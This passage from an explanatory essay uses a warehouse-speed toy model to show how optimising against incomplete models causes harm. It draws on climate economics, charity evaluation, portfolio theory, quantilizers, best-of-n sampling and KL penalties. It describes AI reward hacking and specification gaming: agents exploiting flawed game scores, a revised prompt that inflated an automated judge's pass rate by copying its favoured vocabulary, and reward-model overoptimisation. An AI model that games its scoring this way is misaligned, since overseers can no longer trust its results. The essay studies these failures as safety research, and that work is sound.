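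The cost of cutting emissions also moderates DICE's results. In the working paper that preceded the published article, *Policies, Projections, and the Social Cost of Carbon* (Barrage and Nordhaus, 2023), this cost rises with the 2.6th power of the share of emissions cut. The last cuts are therefore much more expensive than the first, which discourages an immediate jump to zero emissions regardless of the judgmental adjustment.

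A smooth curve can still miss sudden damage. Suppose a vehicle part breaks at any speed above 4.5, reducing the true value by an extra 50. A planner with the otherwise perfect estimate x² would choose 5 and achieve a true value of −25, when 4.5 would have given 24.75. Barrage and Nordhaus put a "warning label" on their damage function for large temperature increases. They calibrated it for warming of 1 to 4 °C, and its quadratic form does not reflect possible thresholds beyond those in the tipping-point study.

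Critics consider this a serious weakness. *Economists' erroneous estimates of damages from climate change* (2021) disputes the grounds for using a quadratic function without sharp thresholds in an earlier version of DICE. The 2023 version partly addresses this criticism by including tipping points, but it spreads their cost along a smooth curve. CleanTechnica's *How Climate Economics Got the Risks Wrong* (2026) reports on a study by researchers associated with the University of Exeter and the think tank Carbon Tracker, who argue that widely used economic models underestimate climate risk because they smooth impacts over time and ignore shocks and cascading failures.

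There is some evidence that steeper damage curves change the best policy less than one might expect. *The comparative importance for optimal climate policy of discounting, inequalities and catastrophes* tested two much steeper curves in RICE, the regional version of DICE. Half of world output is lost at 6 °C of warming in one and at 4 °C in the other. Both curves led to larger emissions cuts, but for most reasonable settings the effect was small compared with that of assumptions about how damage falls on rich and poor. The shape of the damage curve may still be important, because its effect was small only relative to the large effect of those assumptions.

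### GiveWell's adjustments for excluded effects

GiveWell, an American non-profit that recommends charities, estimates how much good each programme does per dollar. It leaves many effects out of its core models to keep the calculations manageable. GiveWell (2020) describes its "adjustments for excluded effects" as best guesses about the impact of these effects. Separate downside adjustments cover risks such as wasted treatments and poor monitoring.

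GiveWell's *Malaria Consortium — ITN Campaign in Ondo State, Nigeria, 2025*, which covers a grant for distributing insecticide-treated bed nets, raises its cost-effectiveness estimate by 38% to account for additional benefits and downsides. The plausible range for this adjustment is 27% to 51%, which would make the programme between 15 and 18 times as cost-effective as GiveWell's benchmark. Those figures imply about 12 times without the adjustment and 16 with it. Uncertainty about malaria deaths among young children matters more, since it moves the result between 8 and 25 times the benchmark.

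A percentage adjustment didn't slow the warehouse vehicles, but it can change a choice between programmes. Suppose one programme scores 10 before a 38% upward adjustment and another scores 12 before a 10% upward adjustment. The adjusted scores are 13.8 and 13.2, so the ranking reverses. The adjustments don't determine how much money each programme should get, though. If every dollar given to the first programme were worth 13.8, a planner maximising the total score would give it the whole budget. GiveWell also estimates how much more money each charity can use, and limits its grants accordingly.

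One of GiveWell's adjustments does account for diminishing returns. In some places, extra money for bed nets pays for distributing them every three years instead of every four, rather than reaching more people in each campaign. GiveWell lowers its estimate for these places because the extra money does less good there. The estimate is for the effect of additional spending, not the programme's average effect, which is similar to asking what would be lost by adding one more unit of speed.

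In an entry to a contest for criticism of GiveWell's work, Joshi objects to how GiveWell sets these adjustments. He says it implicitly starts by assuming that each excluded effect is zero and moves away from zero only as evidence accumulates. This is cautious when the excluded effect is a benefit, because an uncertain benefit then adds little to the score, but it overstates the programme's value when the effect is a harm. The warehouse example supports his point, since a default damage figure of zero led the planner to run the vehicles at top speed.

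According to *How We Plan to Approach Uncertainty in Our Cost-Effectiveness Models*, GiveWell separately guards against overestimated benefits by sceptically adjusting key inputs, such as the measured effect of vitamin A supplements, before comparing programmes. This makes it less likely to choose a programme because of a lucky trial result, but it can't account for a harm that nobody has considered.

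### Black and Litterman's blend of views and market weights

Portfolio optimisers need an expected return for every asset, but investors usually have opinions about only a few. Investors fill the gaps with other figures, such as historical averages, and the optimiser relies on those figures as much as on firmly held opinions. In *Global Asset Allocation With Equities, Bonds, and Currencies*, Black and Litterman (1991) used historical average returns from seven countries and banned short positions, and the optimiser put money into only two of the 14 stock and bond markets.

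Their remedy starts from the portfolio that investors hold in total, with each asset weighted by its market value. They work out the expected returns that would make this portfolio the best choice:

Π = δΣW

Here W lists the market weights, Σ is the table of variances and covariances, and δ reflects investors' aversion to risk. An investor with no opinions gets the market portfolio back, with most of the currency risk hedged. Howitt used the same approach on farms, choosing a cost curve that made the observed acreage optimal.

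The investor then adds views, such as "stocks will beat bonds by 2 percentage points", and states how confident they are in each one. The method averages the views with the market-implied returns, giving more weight to whichever is less uncertain. It also adjusts the expected returns of related assets. In one example, an investor expects asset A to beat asset B by 2 points but isn't certain, while the market-implied returns are equal. The blended difference is 1.6 points.

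Black and Litterman tested a modest view that American bonds would do somewhat better than the market implied, and American stocks somewhat worse. Changing only those two expected returns produced a portfolio with 112.9% in American bonds, −30.6% in American stocks and −42.4% in Canadian bonds. Blending a very similar view with the returns the market implied gave 67.0% in American bonds and 3.3% in American stocks, with no short positions in stocks or bonds. The improvement came from adjusting the other assets' returns to fit the view, not from weakening the view, since the investor was fully confident of it in the blended case.

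Forecasts entered with high confidence still produced extreme portfolios. When Black and Litterman assigned full confidence to a set of forecasts by Goldman Sachs economists, the optimiser gave Australian bonds a weight of 108.3% and French bonds a weight of −65.4%. When they assigned less confidence, these weights shrank to 42.4% and −21.0%.

The stated confidence is therefore itself an important judgement. The two similar assets have volatilities of 20% and a correlation of 0.95. Suppose the market holds them equally and implies a return of 5.5% on each, and an investor expects asset 2 to beat asset 1 by one percentage point.

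| Weight on the investor's view | Expected returns | Weight of asset 1 | Weight of asset 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 5% and 6% | −127% | 227% |
| 50% | 5.25% and 5.75% | −39% | 139% |
| 10% | 5.45% and 5.55% | 32% | 68% |
| 0% | 5.5% and 5.5% | 50% | 50% |

The optimiser shorts asset 1 even when the view and the market have equal weight, and stops only when the view's weight falls below about 28%. *Deconstructing Black Litterman*, a critique from Michaud's firm, likewise objects that portfolios built this way often have large short or leveraged positions, and Black and Litterman's own figures support the objection.

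The approach improves on asking for one estimate at a time because the market supplies a starting figure for every asset, including those the investor has never considered. The warehouse firm could similarly start from its managers' past settings. Suppose they ran the vehicles at a speed of 4 and kept the horns at 0.1. If the firm assumes that these settings were the best available and that each omitted cost grows with the square of its control variable, it can infer costs of 1.25x² and 0.5y². Both inferred costs are wrong, but using them leads the planner to repeat the managers' settings and achieve a true value of 24 instead of −74.

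The firm gets this protection only if its managers' habits were sensible, and so far it has done no better than if it had left them in charge. The planner becomes useful when conditions change. If each unit of speed became worth 12 in deliveries instead of 10, the planner would raise the speed from 4 to 4.8, though the best speed would be 6.

It is harder to establish whether blending earns investors more money. Black and Litterman simulated three strategies over the ten years to August 1991. Investing in high-yielding currencies and in stock markets with high dividends relative to bond yields did remarkably well, while buying high-yielding bonds did not improve returns. As they point out, the method requires views as an input, so any such simulation also tests the strategy that supplies them.

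## Does comparing options instead of maximising prevent extremes?

Instead of asking the planner for the best speed, the warehouse firm could also propose a few speeds and ask it only to compare them. Officials can likewise compare three routes for a bypass without claiming that any of them is the best possible. The planner still scores a speed x at 10x and omits damage of x², so the question is whether comparing only a few speeds makes that omission less harmful.

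### When a comparison is right

Suppose option A scores higher than option B in the planner's model. A is truly better exactly when

modelled value of A − modelled value of B > omitted value of B − omitted value of A

The right-hand side is how much worse the omitted effects are for the principal under A than under the other option. Any effect that is the same under both options, such as the warehouse rent, cancels out.

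If speed b is faster than speed a, the extra deliveries at b are worth 10(b − a), and the extra damage is b² − a², or (b − a)(b + a). Dividing both by b − a shows that b is better exactly when a + b is below 10. The planner always prefers the faster speed, so it correctly prefers 4 to 2, which raises true value from 16 to 24, but wrongly prefers 6 to 5.

The comparison can be right even when the two speeds are far apart. Speeds of 1 and 8 add up to 9, so the planner is right to prefer 8, which has a true value of 16, to 1, which has a true value of 9.

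Effects cancel more often when the options differ in fewer respects. Horns at loudness y do y² of damage to hearing, which the model also omits. If both options set the horns at 0.1, this damage cancels. If one option is a speed of 4 with silent horns and the other is a speed of 5 with the loudest horns, the planner prefers the second by 51 to 40, and the firm gets a true value of −74 instead of 24. A shared effect also cancels fully only if it doesn't depend on whatever differs between the options. If horns at the same loudness did more harm at higher speeds, part of that harm would not cancel.

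### The menu provides the protection

If the options are 2 and 4, the planner chooses 4, which is worth 24. If they are 4, 6 and 10, it chooses 10, which is worth nothing. Both times it takes the option with the highest score, so comparing options by score is just maximising over a short list. The result cannot be more extreme than the most extreme option on the list.

The outcome therefore depends heavily on who lists the options. Managers who have watched the vehicles run at speeds of 2 to 5 will probably propose speeds in that range, and the planner will then choose 5. The managers' knowledge that fast vehicles hurt people has influenced the decision, even though nobody put a figure on the harm. A supplier of motors might propose 8, 9 and 10 instead. If managers are too cautious and propose only 1 and 2, the firm forgoes 9 of the 25 it could have had.

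Comparing options gives no protection against extremes if nobody judges which options go on the menu. Suppose a program draws speeds at random between 0 and 10. With two speeds on the menu, the planner's choice has an average true value of 16.7, the same as a single speed drawn at random. The average falls to 7.6 with ten speeds and to about 1 with 100, because a longer menu is more likely to include a speed close to 10. AI developers use this kind of procedure, called best-of-n sampling, with language models.

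### Repeated comparisons climb to the limit

Suppose the firm runs its vehicles at a speed of 4, and every month someone proposes going one unit faster. The planner compares the proposal with the current speed, and the firm adopts whichever scores higher.

| Proposed speed | Gain in modelled value | Change in true value | True value afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | +1 | 25 |
| 6 | 10 | −1 | 24 |
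| 7 | 10 | −3 | 21 |
| 8 | 10 | −5 | 16 |
| 9 | 10 | −7 | 9 |
| 10 | 10 | −9 | 0 |

After six comparisons, the firm reaches the speed a maximising planner would have chosen immediately. A proposal wins only if it scores higher than the current speed, so the score never falls, and it keeps rising as long as faster proposals arrive. The order and size of the proposals affect only how long the firm takes to get there.

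Requiring a proposal to win by some margin protects the firm only against omissions no larger than that margin. With a margin of 30, every one-unit increase in speed fails and the vehicles stay at 4. But a proposal to go straight to 10 wins by 60, and true value falls from 24 to 0. The comparison omits the increase in damage between the two speeds, which is 84 and so exceeds the margin.

Trying each new speed and counting the repairs and injuries would work better. If the harm appeared quickly, the firm would find after a trial at 6 that the true value had fallen from 25 to 24, and it could return to its previous speed.

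### The optimizer's curse

Even when every option is sensible, the one with the highest estimate usually turns out worse than expected because of random errors in the estimates, like the robot plans that scored well only because the model overestimated them. Decision analysts call this the optimizer's curse. It resembles the winner's curse in bidding for contracts, where the lowest bidder has probably underestimated the cost.

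If all the options are equally good and their errors are independent and normally distributed, the average overestimate depends only on the number of options.

| Options on the menu | Average overestimate of the winner, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 |
| 10 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 |

Comparing ten options instead of 1,000 roughly halves the overestimate, but longer plans increase it. If each step adds an independent error of the same size, the overestimate grows with the square root of the number of steps, according to a formula in *A Selection Premium Decomposition for the Expected Maximum of Random Walks* (2026). For 100 equally good plans whose errors have a standard deviation of 1 per step, the overestimate is 2.5 after one step and 12.5 after 25.

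The optimizer's curse weakens when some options really are better than others. Smith and Winkler (2007), in *Correction to: The Optimizer's Curse*, give figures for three options whose true values are evenly spaced and whose estimation errors have a standard deviation of 1.

| Gap between neighbouring true values | Average overestimate of the winner | Chance of choosing the best option |
|---|---|---|
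| 0 | 0.85 | 33% |
| 1 | 0.54 | 73% |
| 2 | 0.21 | 92% |
| 3 | 0.07 | 98% |

The 2006 paper that introduced the term "optimizer's curse" gave an overestimate of only 0.22 for a gap of 1, because of a mistake in the simulation. The overestimate therefore shrinks more slowly as the gap grows than first reported.

### Shrinking the estimates

The remedy that Smith and Winkler proposed is to pull each estimate towards what one would have expected before making it. Suppose options of this kind have true values that average M, with a standard deviation of τ, and the estimate V has an error with a standard deviation of σ. If both follow normal distributions, the best forecast of the option's true value is

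M + α(V − M), where α = τ²/(τ² + σ²)

Statisticians call this Bayesian shrinkage. The factor α lies between 0 and 1, and a noisier estimate has a lower α.

For example, suppose a charity compares ten programmes whose true values average 0, and τ and σ are both 1. The highest estimate averages 2.18, but that programme's true value averages only 1.09. Here α is one half, so shrinkage halves every estimate and makes the forecast correct on average. The order of the estimates doesn't change, so the charity still chooses the same programme.

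In a case like this, the optimizer's curse inflates the estimate of the result but doesn't make the choice worse, which is how Gelman (2026) describes it in *The optimizer's curse*. The inflated estimate still matters to anyone deciding whether to fund the winner at all, or how much to spend on the search.

The choice can change when some estimates are noisier than others. Suppose the charity has careful estimates for ten programmes (σ = 0.5) and rough estimates for ten others (σ = 2). The true values in both groups average 0 with a standard deviation of 1.

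| Estimates | Factor α | Average of the highest estimate | Average true value of that programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 0.8 | 1.72 | 1.38 |
| Rough | 0.2 | 3.44 | 0.69 |

The programme with the highest estimate will usually be one with a rough estimate, and on average it does half as much good as the programme with the highest careful estimate. After shrinkage, a rough estimate has to be four times as high as a careful one to rank above it. The same bias affects planners that use learned world models, whose errors tend to be largest for unfamiliar actions.

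Shrinkage can even produce a moderate speed in the warehouse, but only with the right assumption about errors. If the analyst expects equally large errors at every speed, the shrunk score still rises with speed and the planner chooses 10. If instead M is 0 and the expected error grows in proportion to speed, reaching τ at a speed of c, the shrunk score is 10x/(1 + x²/c²), which peaks at x = c. Setting c at 5 gives the best speed, setting it at 8 gives a speed of 8 and a true value of 16, and setting it at 10 or more gives a speed of 10. The analyst effectively chooses the speed by judging where the model stops being reliable. The formula also assumes that errors average zero, but the warehouse model overestimates the value of every speed above 0.

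### Objections to shrinkage

Muehlhauser's *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* called the Bayesian solution straightforward. A former GiveWell analyst, who was in charge of its main cost-effectiveness analyses, disagrees in Coverage Critic's *The Optimizer's Curse & Wrong-Way Reductions*. The analyst accepts that shrinkage may work very well for an organisation with many past estimates and precise measurements of how each project turned out. But most charitable programmes have no such record, and some causes are too new to have one, so nobody knows τ or σ for them.

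The essay also rejects two substitutes for the missing data. One is treating all outcomes as equally likely, which the analyst considers a good rule of thumb in some situations and a terrible one in others. The other is intuition. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of GiveWell, argued that estimates need a Bayesian adjustment but that a formula can rarely make it well, because it leaves out much of what he knows. The analyst replies that anyone who can draw their prior expectations as a distribution can calculate the adjustment. If Karnofsky can't, the analyst argues, he is using ordinary judgement, and calling it Bayesian makes it sound more rigorous than it is.

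The underlying disagreement is about whether all uncertainty can be put into probabilities. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whom the essay criticises, holds that people have to turn their uncertainty into a probability in order to act. The analyst thinks people can decide in other ways, for example by favouring options that look good under several different models. Soares's side has a point about shrinkage, because using an estimate unadjusted means setting α to 1, which is also an assumption and usually a worse one. But the essay is right that a made-up α can mislead.

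This easily happens in the charity's choice if the analyst believes that true values have a standard deviation of 2 instead of 1. α then rises to 0.94 for careful estimates and 0.5 for rough ones, so typical winners of 1.72 and 3.44 shrink to 1.62 and 1.72, and the rough estimate wins again. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (2025) warns that Bayesian corrections are sensitive to such assumptions, arguably more so after selection. It proposes a separate shrinkage factor for each experiment to reduce the problem.

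The lack of data is a weaker objection for a planner that makes similar decisions every day. The warehouse firm can record the planner's forecasts and the actual outcomes, and estimate both quantities from this record, provided it measures repairs and injuries as well as deliveries.

### Equal shares against optimised portfolios

Finance researchers have tested how much optimisation helps when the estimates are noisy. The simplest alternative is the 1/N rule, which puts an equal share of the money into each of N assets and needs no estimates. *Optimal Versus Naive Diversification* (DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal, 2009) compared this rule with 14 models, including standard mean–variance optimisation and versions designed to cope with estimation error, on seven datasets.

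In their basic test, DeMiguel and colleagues estimated each model's inputs from the previous five or ten years of monthly returns and used the model to choose a portfolio for the next month. They then moved the window forward a month and repeated the process. No model was consistently better than equal shares on the Sharpe ratio, turnover (the amount of trading required) or certainty-equivalent return (the risk-free return an investor would accept in exchange for the portfolio). They concluded that estimation error more than offset the gains from optimal diversification. They calculated that the optimising strategies would need around 3,000 months (250 years) of data to beat equal shares with 25 assets, and about 6,000 months (500 years) with 50.

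Yuan and Zhou (2024), in *Why Naive 1/N Diversification Is Not So Naive*, derive similar figures from a formula. With N assets and T months of data, both large, standard optimisation achieves this share of the best possible Sharpe ratio:

√[(1 − η)/(1 + η/S²)], where η = N/T

Here S is the best possible monthly Sharpe ratio. They set S at 0.144, close to the American stock market's ratio, and assume that equal shares achieve 85% of it. With 25 assets and ten years of data, the formula gives the optimiser 27% of S. The optimiser needs 3,205 months of data to reach 85%.

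Dividing money equally among assets provably approaches the best possible portfolio as the number of assets grows, if a single factor drives all returns and the remaining risks average out. The rule's success therefore depends partly on how markets behave, and it may work less well in other planning problems.

Defenders of optimisation have mostly criticised the inputs it was given. Kritzman and colleagues' objection to short samples applies to this test, which used at most ten years of returns. *In Defense of Portfolio Optimization* (Allen, Lizieri and Satchell, 2019) found that investors with even modest forecasting ability gain substantially from the mean–variance approach, after trading costs. Both replies assume better information than the test supplied, so they are compatible with its result.

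Gelmini and Uberti (2024), in *The equally weighted portfolio still remains a challenging benchmark*, repeated the test on six of the datasets with returns up to 2023. Again, no strategy won on every dataset, but strategies from the original study achieved a significantly higher Sharpe ratio than equal shares in 19 of 72 comparisons, compared with five in the original study. Gelmini and Uberti attribute the increase to more volatile markets. They used a 10% significance level, so about seven of the 72 comparisons would be significant by chance if no strategy were truly better.

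Their results for standard optimisation also show the effect of more data. The monthly Sharpe ratios below are for two sets of American shares, one grouped by industry and the other by S&P 500 sector.

| Portfolio | Industries | S&P sectors |
|---|---|---|
| Optimised with hindsight | 0.55 | 0.49 |
| Equal shares | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| Optimised on the previous ten years | 0.06 | 0.14 |
| Optimised on all earlier data | 0.39 | 0.12 |

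With ten years of data, the optimiser did worse than equal shares in both datasets. With all earlier data, it did much better on industries but not on sectors. The industry returns begin in 1982 and the sector returns in 2002, so the longer record may explain the difference, but two datasets are too few to confirm this.

These studies show that a rule that ignores the estimates can beat one that relies on them too heavily. They don't test omitted effects, because the researchers could measure everything that counted in their tests. The 1/N rule's performance also depends on which assets are available, since it gives a fraudulent company the same share as a sound one. Many of the "assets" in these datasets were diversified portfolios, so an equal split was already fairly safe.

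### What theory guarantees for a finite menu

When a planner can vary its policy continuously, an imperfect model almost always ranks some pair of policies wrongly. Such errors are easier to avoid when the planner chooses from a finite set. In 2022 Joar Skalse and colleagues proved that, for any true reward function and almost any finite set of policies, a different reward function can distinguish between some of the policies without ever reversing the true ranking. They call such a pair of reward functions unhackable.

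A safe proxy can differ from the true values because it may contain ties. Suppose the menu of speeds is 2, 4 and 5, with true values of 16, 24 and 25. A proxy that scores the slowest speed 0 and the other two 1 is much cruder than the true values, but it never ranks a worse speed above a better one. The planner may pick 4 instead of 5 and lose 1 unit of true value. On other menus, the loss from a tie at the top could be much larger.

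The proof gradually changes the true reward function into its opposite, which would reverse every ranking. Along the way, two policies that the true reward ranked differently must get equal scores for the first time. No pair has reversed at that point, so the reward function reached there is safe, as long as some other policies still have different scores.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* found that this last step needs an extra condition. Suppose three policies divide four hours between loading and waiting, with 1, 2 and 3 hours of loading. Each policy swaps one more hour of waiting for loading than the one before, so any reward per hour ranks the three in order of loading, ranks them in the opposite order, or makes them all equal. No reward function can make just two of them equal, so the only useful proxy is one that reproduces the true ranking. The corrected theorem excludes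 menus like this, where the policies' counts of actions in each state all lie on a single line. This excludes every menu of two policies, because two points always lie on a line. The paper regards the correction as minor because larger menus rarely have this property.

The theorem shows that a safe proxy exists but doesn't help a designer recognise it. On the menu of speeds 4, 6 and 10, a score that penalised only the highest speed would be safe, while the planner's own score of 10x is not. To tell the two scores apart, the designer must know that 10 is the worst of the three speeds, and a designer who knew that could have left it off the menu.

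*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* found no matching guarantee for errors in the world model. Its counterexample has two states, two actions and three policies. In each state, one action earns 1 and the other earns nothing. The first policy always takes the rewarded action, the second never does, and the third takes the same action in both states, so it is rewarded in only one. Whatever the world model predicts about the next state, the first policy ranks best and the second worst. Every world model therefore ranks the policies the same way, so none can give the kind of different but safe ranking that the theorem on rewards guarantees.

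This failure of the guarantee is harmless, because no error in the world model could mislead a planner choosing among those three policies. But finite menus do not always give this protection. The machine with a safe button and a risky one offered only two choices, and a model that swapped the buttons ranked them wrongly. The paper leaves open which tasks and finite menus allow a world model's rankings to differ from the true ones without reversing the order of any two policies. According to the paper, a simple condition probably does not exist, because a policy's value depends on the world model in a more complicated way than on the reward.

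## Can an AI planner be limited in how hard it optimises?

Comparing options by score protects the warehouse firm only if someone excludes the dangerous speeds from the options. Most AI planners generate their own options, so nobody does this. Their designers can instead weaken the search, so that the planner accepts a high score without searching for the highest. The warehouse planner again scores a speed x, from 0 to 10, at 10x and omits damage of x².

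### Good enough can still be extreme

In the 1950s the economist Herbert Simon coined the word "satisficing" for choosing an option that is good enough instead of looking for the best. Someone selling a house, for example, might decide on an acceptable price and take the first offer that reaches it.

If the firm will accept any modelled value of 40 or more, every speed from 4 to 10 qualifies. A planner that tries speeds from the bottom up stops at 4, where the true value is 24, but one that starts at the top stops at 10, where the true value is 0. Choosing at random among the acceptable speeds gives an average true value of 18. A threshold rules out options with low scores, but extreme options tend to score high and so pass it. People who satisfice often make sensible choices because they consider familiar options first.

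The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's announcement *New paper* (2015) mentions another objection, that a satisficing AI system might build a maximiser and hand it the task, since doing so is a very effective way to reach a threshold.

### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposed a more precise kind of satisficer called a quantilizer. It needs a base distribution, which gives the probability of each action under some trusted source, such as a person doing the same job. The quantilizer ranks the actions by score, keeps the top-scoring share q of the base distribution, and picks at random from what remains. With q = 0.1, it picks from the top 10% of what the person might do. With q = 1, it imitates the person, and as q approaches 0, it becomes a maximiser restricted to actions the person might take.

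Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, sets out Taylor's guarantee and its proof. Let D(a) be the base probability of action a and Q(a) the quantilizer's. Discarding all but a share q of the distribution and rescaling the rest multiplies each remaining probability by 1/q, so Q(a) is never more than D(a)/q. If C(a) is the omitted cost of the action and is never negative, then

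expected cost = Σ Q(a)C(a) ≤ (1/q) Σ D(a)C(a)

The expected harm from a 0.1-quantilizer is at most ten times the expected harm from its base distribution, whatever the omitted harms are and however badly the score reflects them.

A quantilizer is most useful against disasters that are very rare under its base distribution. On the railway with 20 switches and more than a million configurations, a maximiser always chooses the worst configuration if its score mistakenly ranks that one highest. A 0.01-quantilizer with the same score chooses it about once in 10,500 decisions if its base distribution treats all configurations as equally likely. Cross and colleagues, whose theorems cover such errors, recommend designs like this instead of relying only on tests before deployment.

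Taylor also proved that quantilizers are optimal when designers know only the average of the omitted costs under the base distribution. In that case, for any other strategy there is a quantilizer with a guarantee at least as good. A strategy that sometimes takes an action the base never takes has no guarantee, because the average gives no information about that action's cost. Carey points out that many methods that add a bonus for imitation to the score and then choose the single best action from a continuous range therefore have no such guarantee.

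### Choosing the base distribution

In the warehouse, the result depends more on the base distribution than on q. The table compares a base that gives all speeds from 0 to 10 equal probability with one that covers only speeds from 2 to 6, the range the managers have experience with.

| Base distribution | q | Speeds the planner picks from | Average true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 10 | 1 | 0 to 10 | 16.7 |
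| 0 to 10 | 0.75 | 2.5 to 10 | 18.75 |
| 0 to 10 | 0.2 | 8 to 10 | 8.7 |
| 2 to 6 | 1 | 2 to 6 | 22.7 |
| 2 to 6 | 0.2 | 5.2 to 6 | 24.6 |

With the wide base, the best q is 0.75, and any q below 0.5 does worse than choosing a speed at random. The guarantee holds at q = 0.2, since average damage rises from 33 to 81, below the limit of 167, but the firm still loses most of its value. With the managers' base, every q improves on the base distribution, because the managers' experience has already excluded the speeds at which the score is most misleading. Even a q close to 0 gives a speed of 6 and a true value of 24.

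A base distribution that looks neutral can still be dangerous. If it consisted of randomly written computer programs, for example, a short program that maximised the score regardless of harm might not be especially rare.

### Limits of the guarantee

A person may, on rare occasions, do something disastrous. Suppose that on one day in 10,000 a manager switches off the vehicles' collision sensors to save time. If switching them off scores highly, a 0.01-quantilizer may do it on one day in 100, and a 0.0001-quantilizer may do it every day.

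The guarantee also assumes that the omitted effects are never benefits. Suppose half of the base distribution's plans bring an omitted benefit of 100 and the other half an omitted harm of 100, so the average is zero. If the harmful plans score higher, a 0.5-quantilizer chooses only those and loses 100. Carey's version of the theorem allows for benefits up to a known limit. If benefits have no limit, only imitating the base distribution has a guarantee.

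Quantilizers can be more dangerous when used repeatedly. If a disaster takes ten unusual steps in a row, each of which scores highly and has a base probability of 10%, the base distribution produces the whole sequence once in 10 billion attempts, but a 0.1-quantilizer that treats each step separately may produce it every time. MIRI acknowledged that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games.

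A designer can avoid this by quantilizing whole ten-step plans, which brings the limit back to ten times the harm expected from the base distribution. The planner then has much less influence over each step. If managers choose each day's speed independently and uniformly between 2 and 6, the top 10% of ten-day plans average about 4.6, compared with 5.8 for a planner that quantilizes each day separately.

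That loss of capability is unavoidable, because a quantilizer doesn't distinguish a brilliant plan from a disastrous one if both score highly and are rare in the base distribution. If people would think of some medical breakthrough once in a million attempts, a 0.01-quantilizer would find it at most once in 10,000 attempts. Lowering q enough to make the breakthrough likely would remove most of the protection.

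### Quantilizers in three simulated games

Carey tested the idea on tasks with deliberately flawed scoring. In Mountain Car, the score rewarded a car for being far to the right, and a planner trained to maximise it stayed on the right-hand hill instead of driving to the finish. In Hopper, a one-legged robot rewarded for leaning forward fell over. In Video Pinball, the planner trapped the ball between two bumpers and collected points indefinitely, which Carey treated as unwanted. The quantilizers learned to imitate the highest-scoring share of recordings of people playing.

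Quantilizers achieved better true results than the maximisers in all three games. In Hopper, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 also did substantially better than imitating all the recordings, while larger values of q made little difference. In the other two games, quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation. The guarantee applied only to pinball, where the omitted effect could only be harmful, so the theory didn't predict where the method would work best. A small q also leaves few recordings to learn from, since the top 10% of the 380 pinball recordings is only 38.

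How to train a quantilizer is still an open problem, as an author at Forethought, which publishes research on advanced AI, wrote in a reply to a reader.

### Best-of-n sampling

Best-of-n sampling, which draws n candidates from the base distribution and returns the one with the highest score, is much easier to use. An action can be returned only if it is among the n draws, so its probability is at most n times its base probability. Best-of-n therefore has the same limit on expected cost as a quantilizer with q = 1/n. With the managers' base of 2 to 6, drawing five speeds and choosing the fastest gives an average true value of 24.57, almost the same as the 0.2-quantilizer's 24.59.

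Researchers usually measure how far such a procedure moves from the base with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL = Σ π(a) ln[π(a)/π₀(a)]

Here π₀ is the base policy and π the new one. The divergence is the logarithm of how many times more likely π makes an action than π₀ does, averaged over the actions π chooses. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) cites an upper limit of ln n − (n − 1)/n for best-of-n. The limit is 1.4 for ten candidates and 5.9 for 1,000, so a hundredfold increase in sampling raises it by only 4.5.

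Wahi warns against using this distance alone to judge the danger. A large move can be harmless, but if the base distribution already contains an exploit, a small change may make it common. A limit on the size of a text edit is an even weaker safeguard. In one system Wahi describes, a revised prompt raised the pass rate on a check of the model's explanations from 23.1% to 80.0% by copying the vocabulary that the automated judge favoured, but the system became no more precise at identifying defects.

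### Penalties for moving away from a reference policy

When developers train a language model to score highly with a reward model, they often subtract a penalty for moving away from the original model. The new policy then maximises

average score − β × KL

where β sets the strength of the penalty. The best policy under this rule multiplies each action's base probability by exp(score/β), then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. Cross and colleagues call a planner of this form a Boltzmann optimiser.

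Suppose the warehouse managers' speeds follow a normal distribution with an average of 4 and a standard deviation of 1. If we ignore the ends of the permitted range, the penalised planner raises the average speed by 10/β and leaves the spread unchanged. The divergence is half the square of that increase.

| β | KL divergence | Average speed | Average true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| No optimisation | 0 | 4 | 23 |
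| 10 | 0.5 | 5 | 24 |
| 5 | 2 | 6 | 23 |
| 3.3 | 4.5 | 7 | 20 |
| 2.5 | 8 | 8 | 15 |

The modelled value rises with each row of the table, but the true value peaks at a divergence of 0.5. The change in true value is d(2.83 − 2d), where d is the square root of the divergence.

Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton found the same pattern in language models in 2022. They used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human judges, trained proxy reward models on its judgements, and then optimised against the proxies. The gold reward rose roughly in line with d at first, then levelled off and fell. For best-of-n, they fitted a curve of the form d(a − bd), like the warehouse curve. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes such overoptimisation as persisting across several methods, including ones that train directly on people's preferences without a separate reward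 model.

### How much optimisation the data can support

Gao and colleagues varied the amount of preference data but found no clean rule for its effect. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. Suppose responses have independent, normally distributed rewards with a standard deviation of σ, and a proxy learns from M comparisons between pairs of responses. With a divergence budget of K, the average gain in true reward is at most

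σ√(2 × the smaller of K and ln(1 + 2pM))

where p is the share of all possible responses that are relevant to a given prompt. The two terms inside the root reflect two separate limits. A policy close to the original can't favour good responses very strongly. And M comparisons provide information about at most 2M responses, of which about 2pM are relevant, so even a perfect judge could do no better than pick the best of those.

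For example, with 300,000 comparisons and a p of one in 1,000, the second term is ln 601, or about 6.4. Raising the divergence budget above 6.4 doesn't raise the limit on the gain, which stays at 3.6 standard deviations. Twice as much data would raise the limit only to 3.8, and doubling the limit would take about 200 million times as much data.

Aouad and colleagues tested the rule with a gold reward model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. They drew 600 responses to each of 1,000 prompts, producing up to 300,000 comparisons. The rule explained 97% to 99% of the variation in their results, and it held for best-of-n, exponential-form policies and noisy judgements.

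They advise letting the divergence budget grow with the logarithm of the amount of data. This addresses errors caused by too few comparisons. Their tests used the same judge to label the data and to measure success, so the labels omitted nothing that counted towards success. If the people labelling warehouse speeds never saw the injuries, more labels would only make the proxy's estimate of the value of speed more accurate.

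### Why heavy-tailed errors escape a KL penalty

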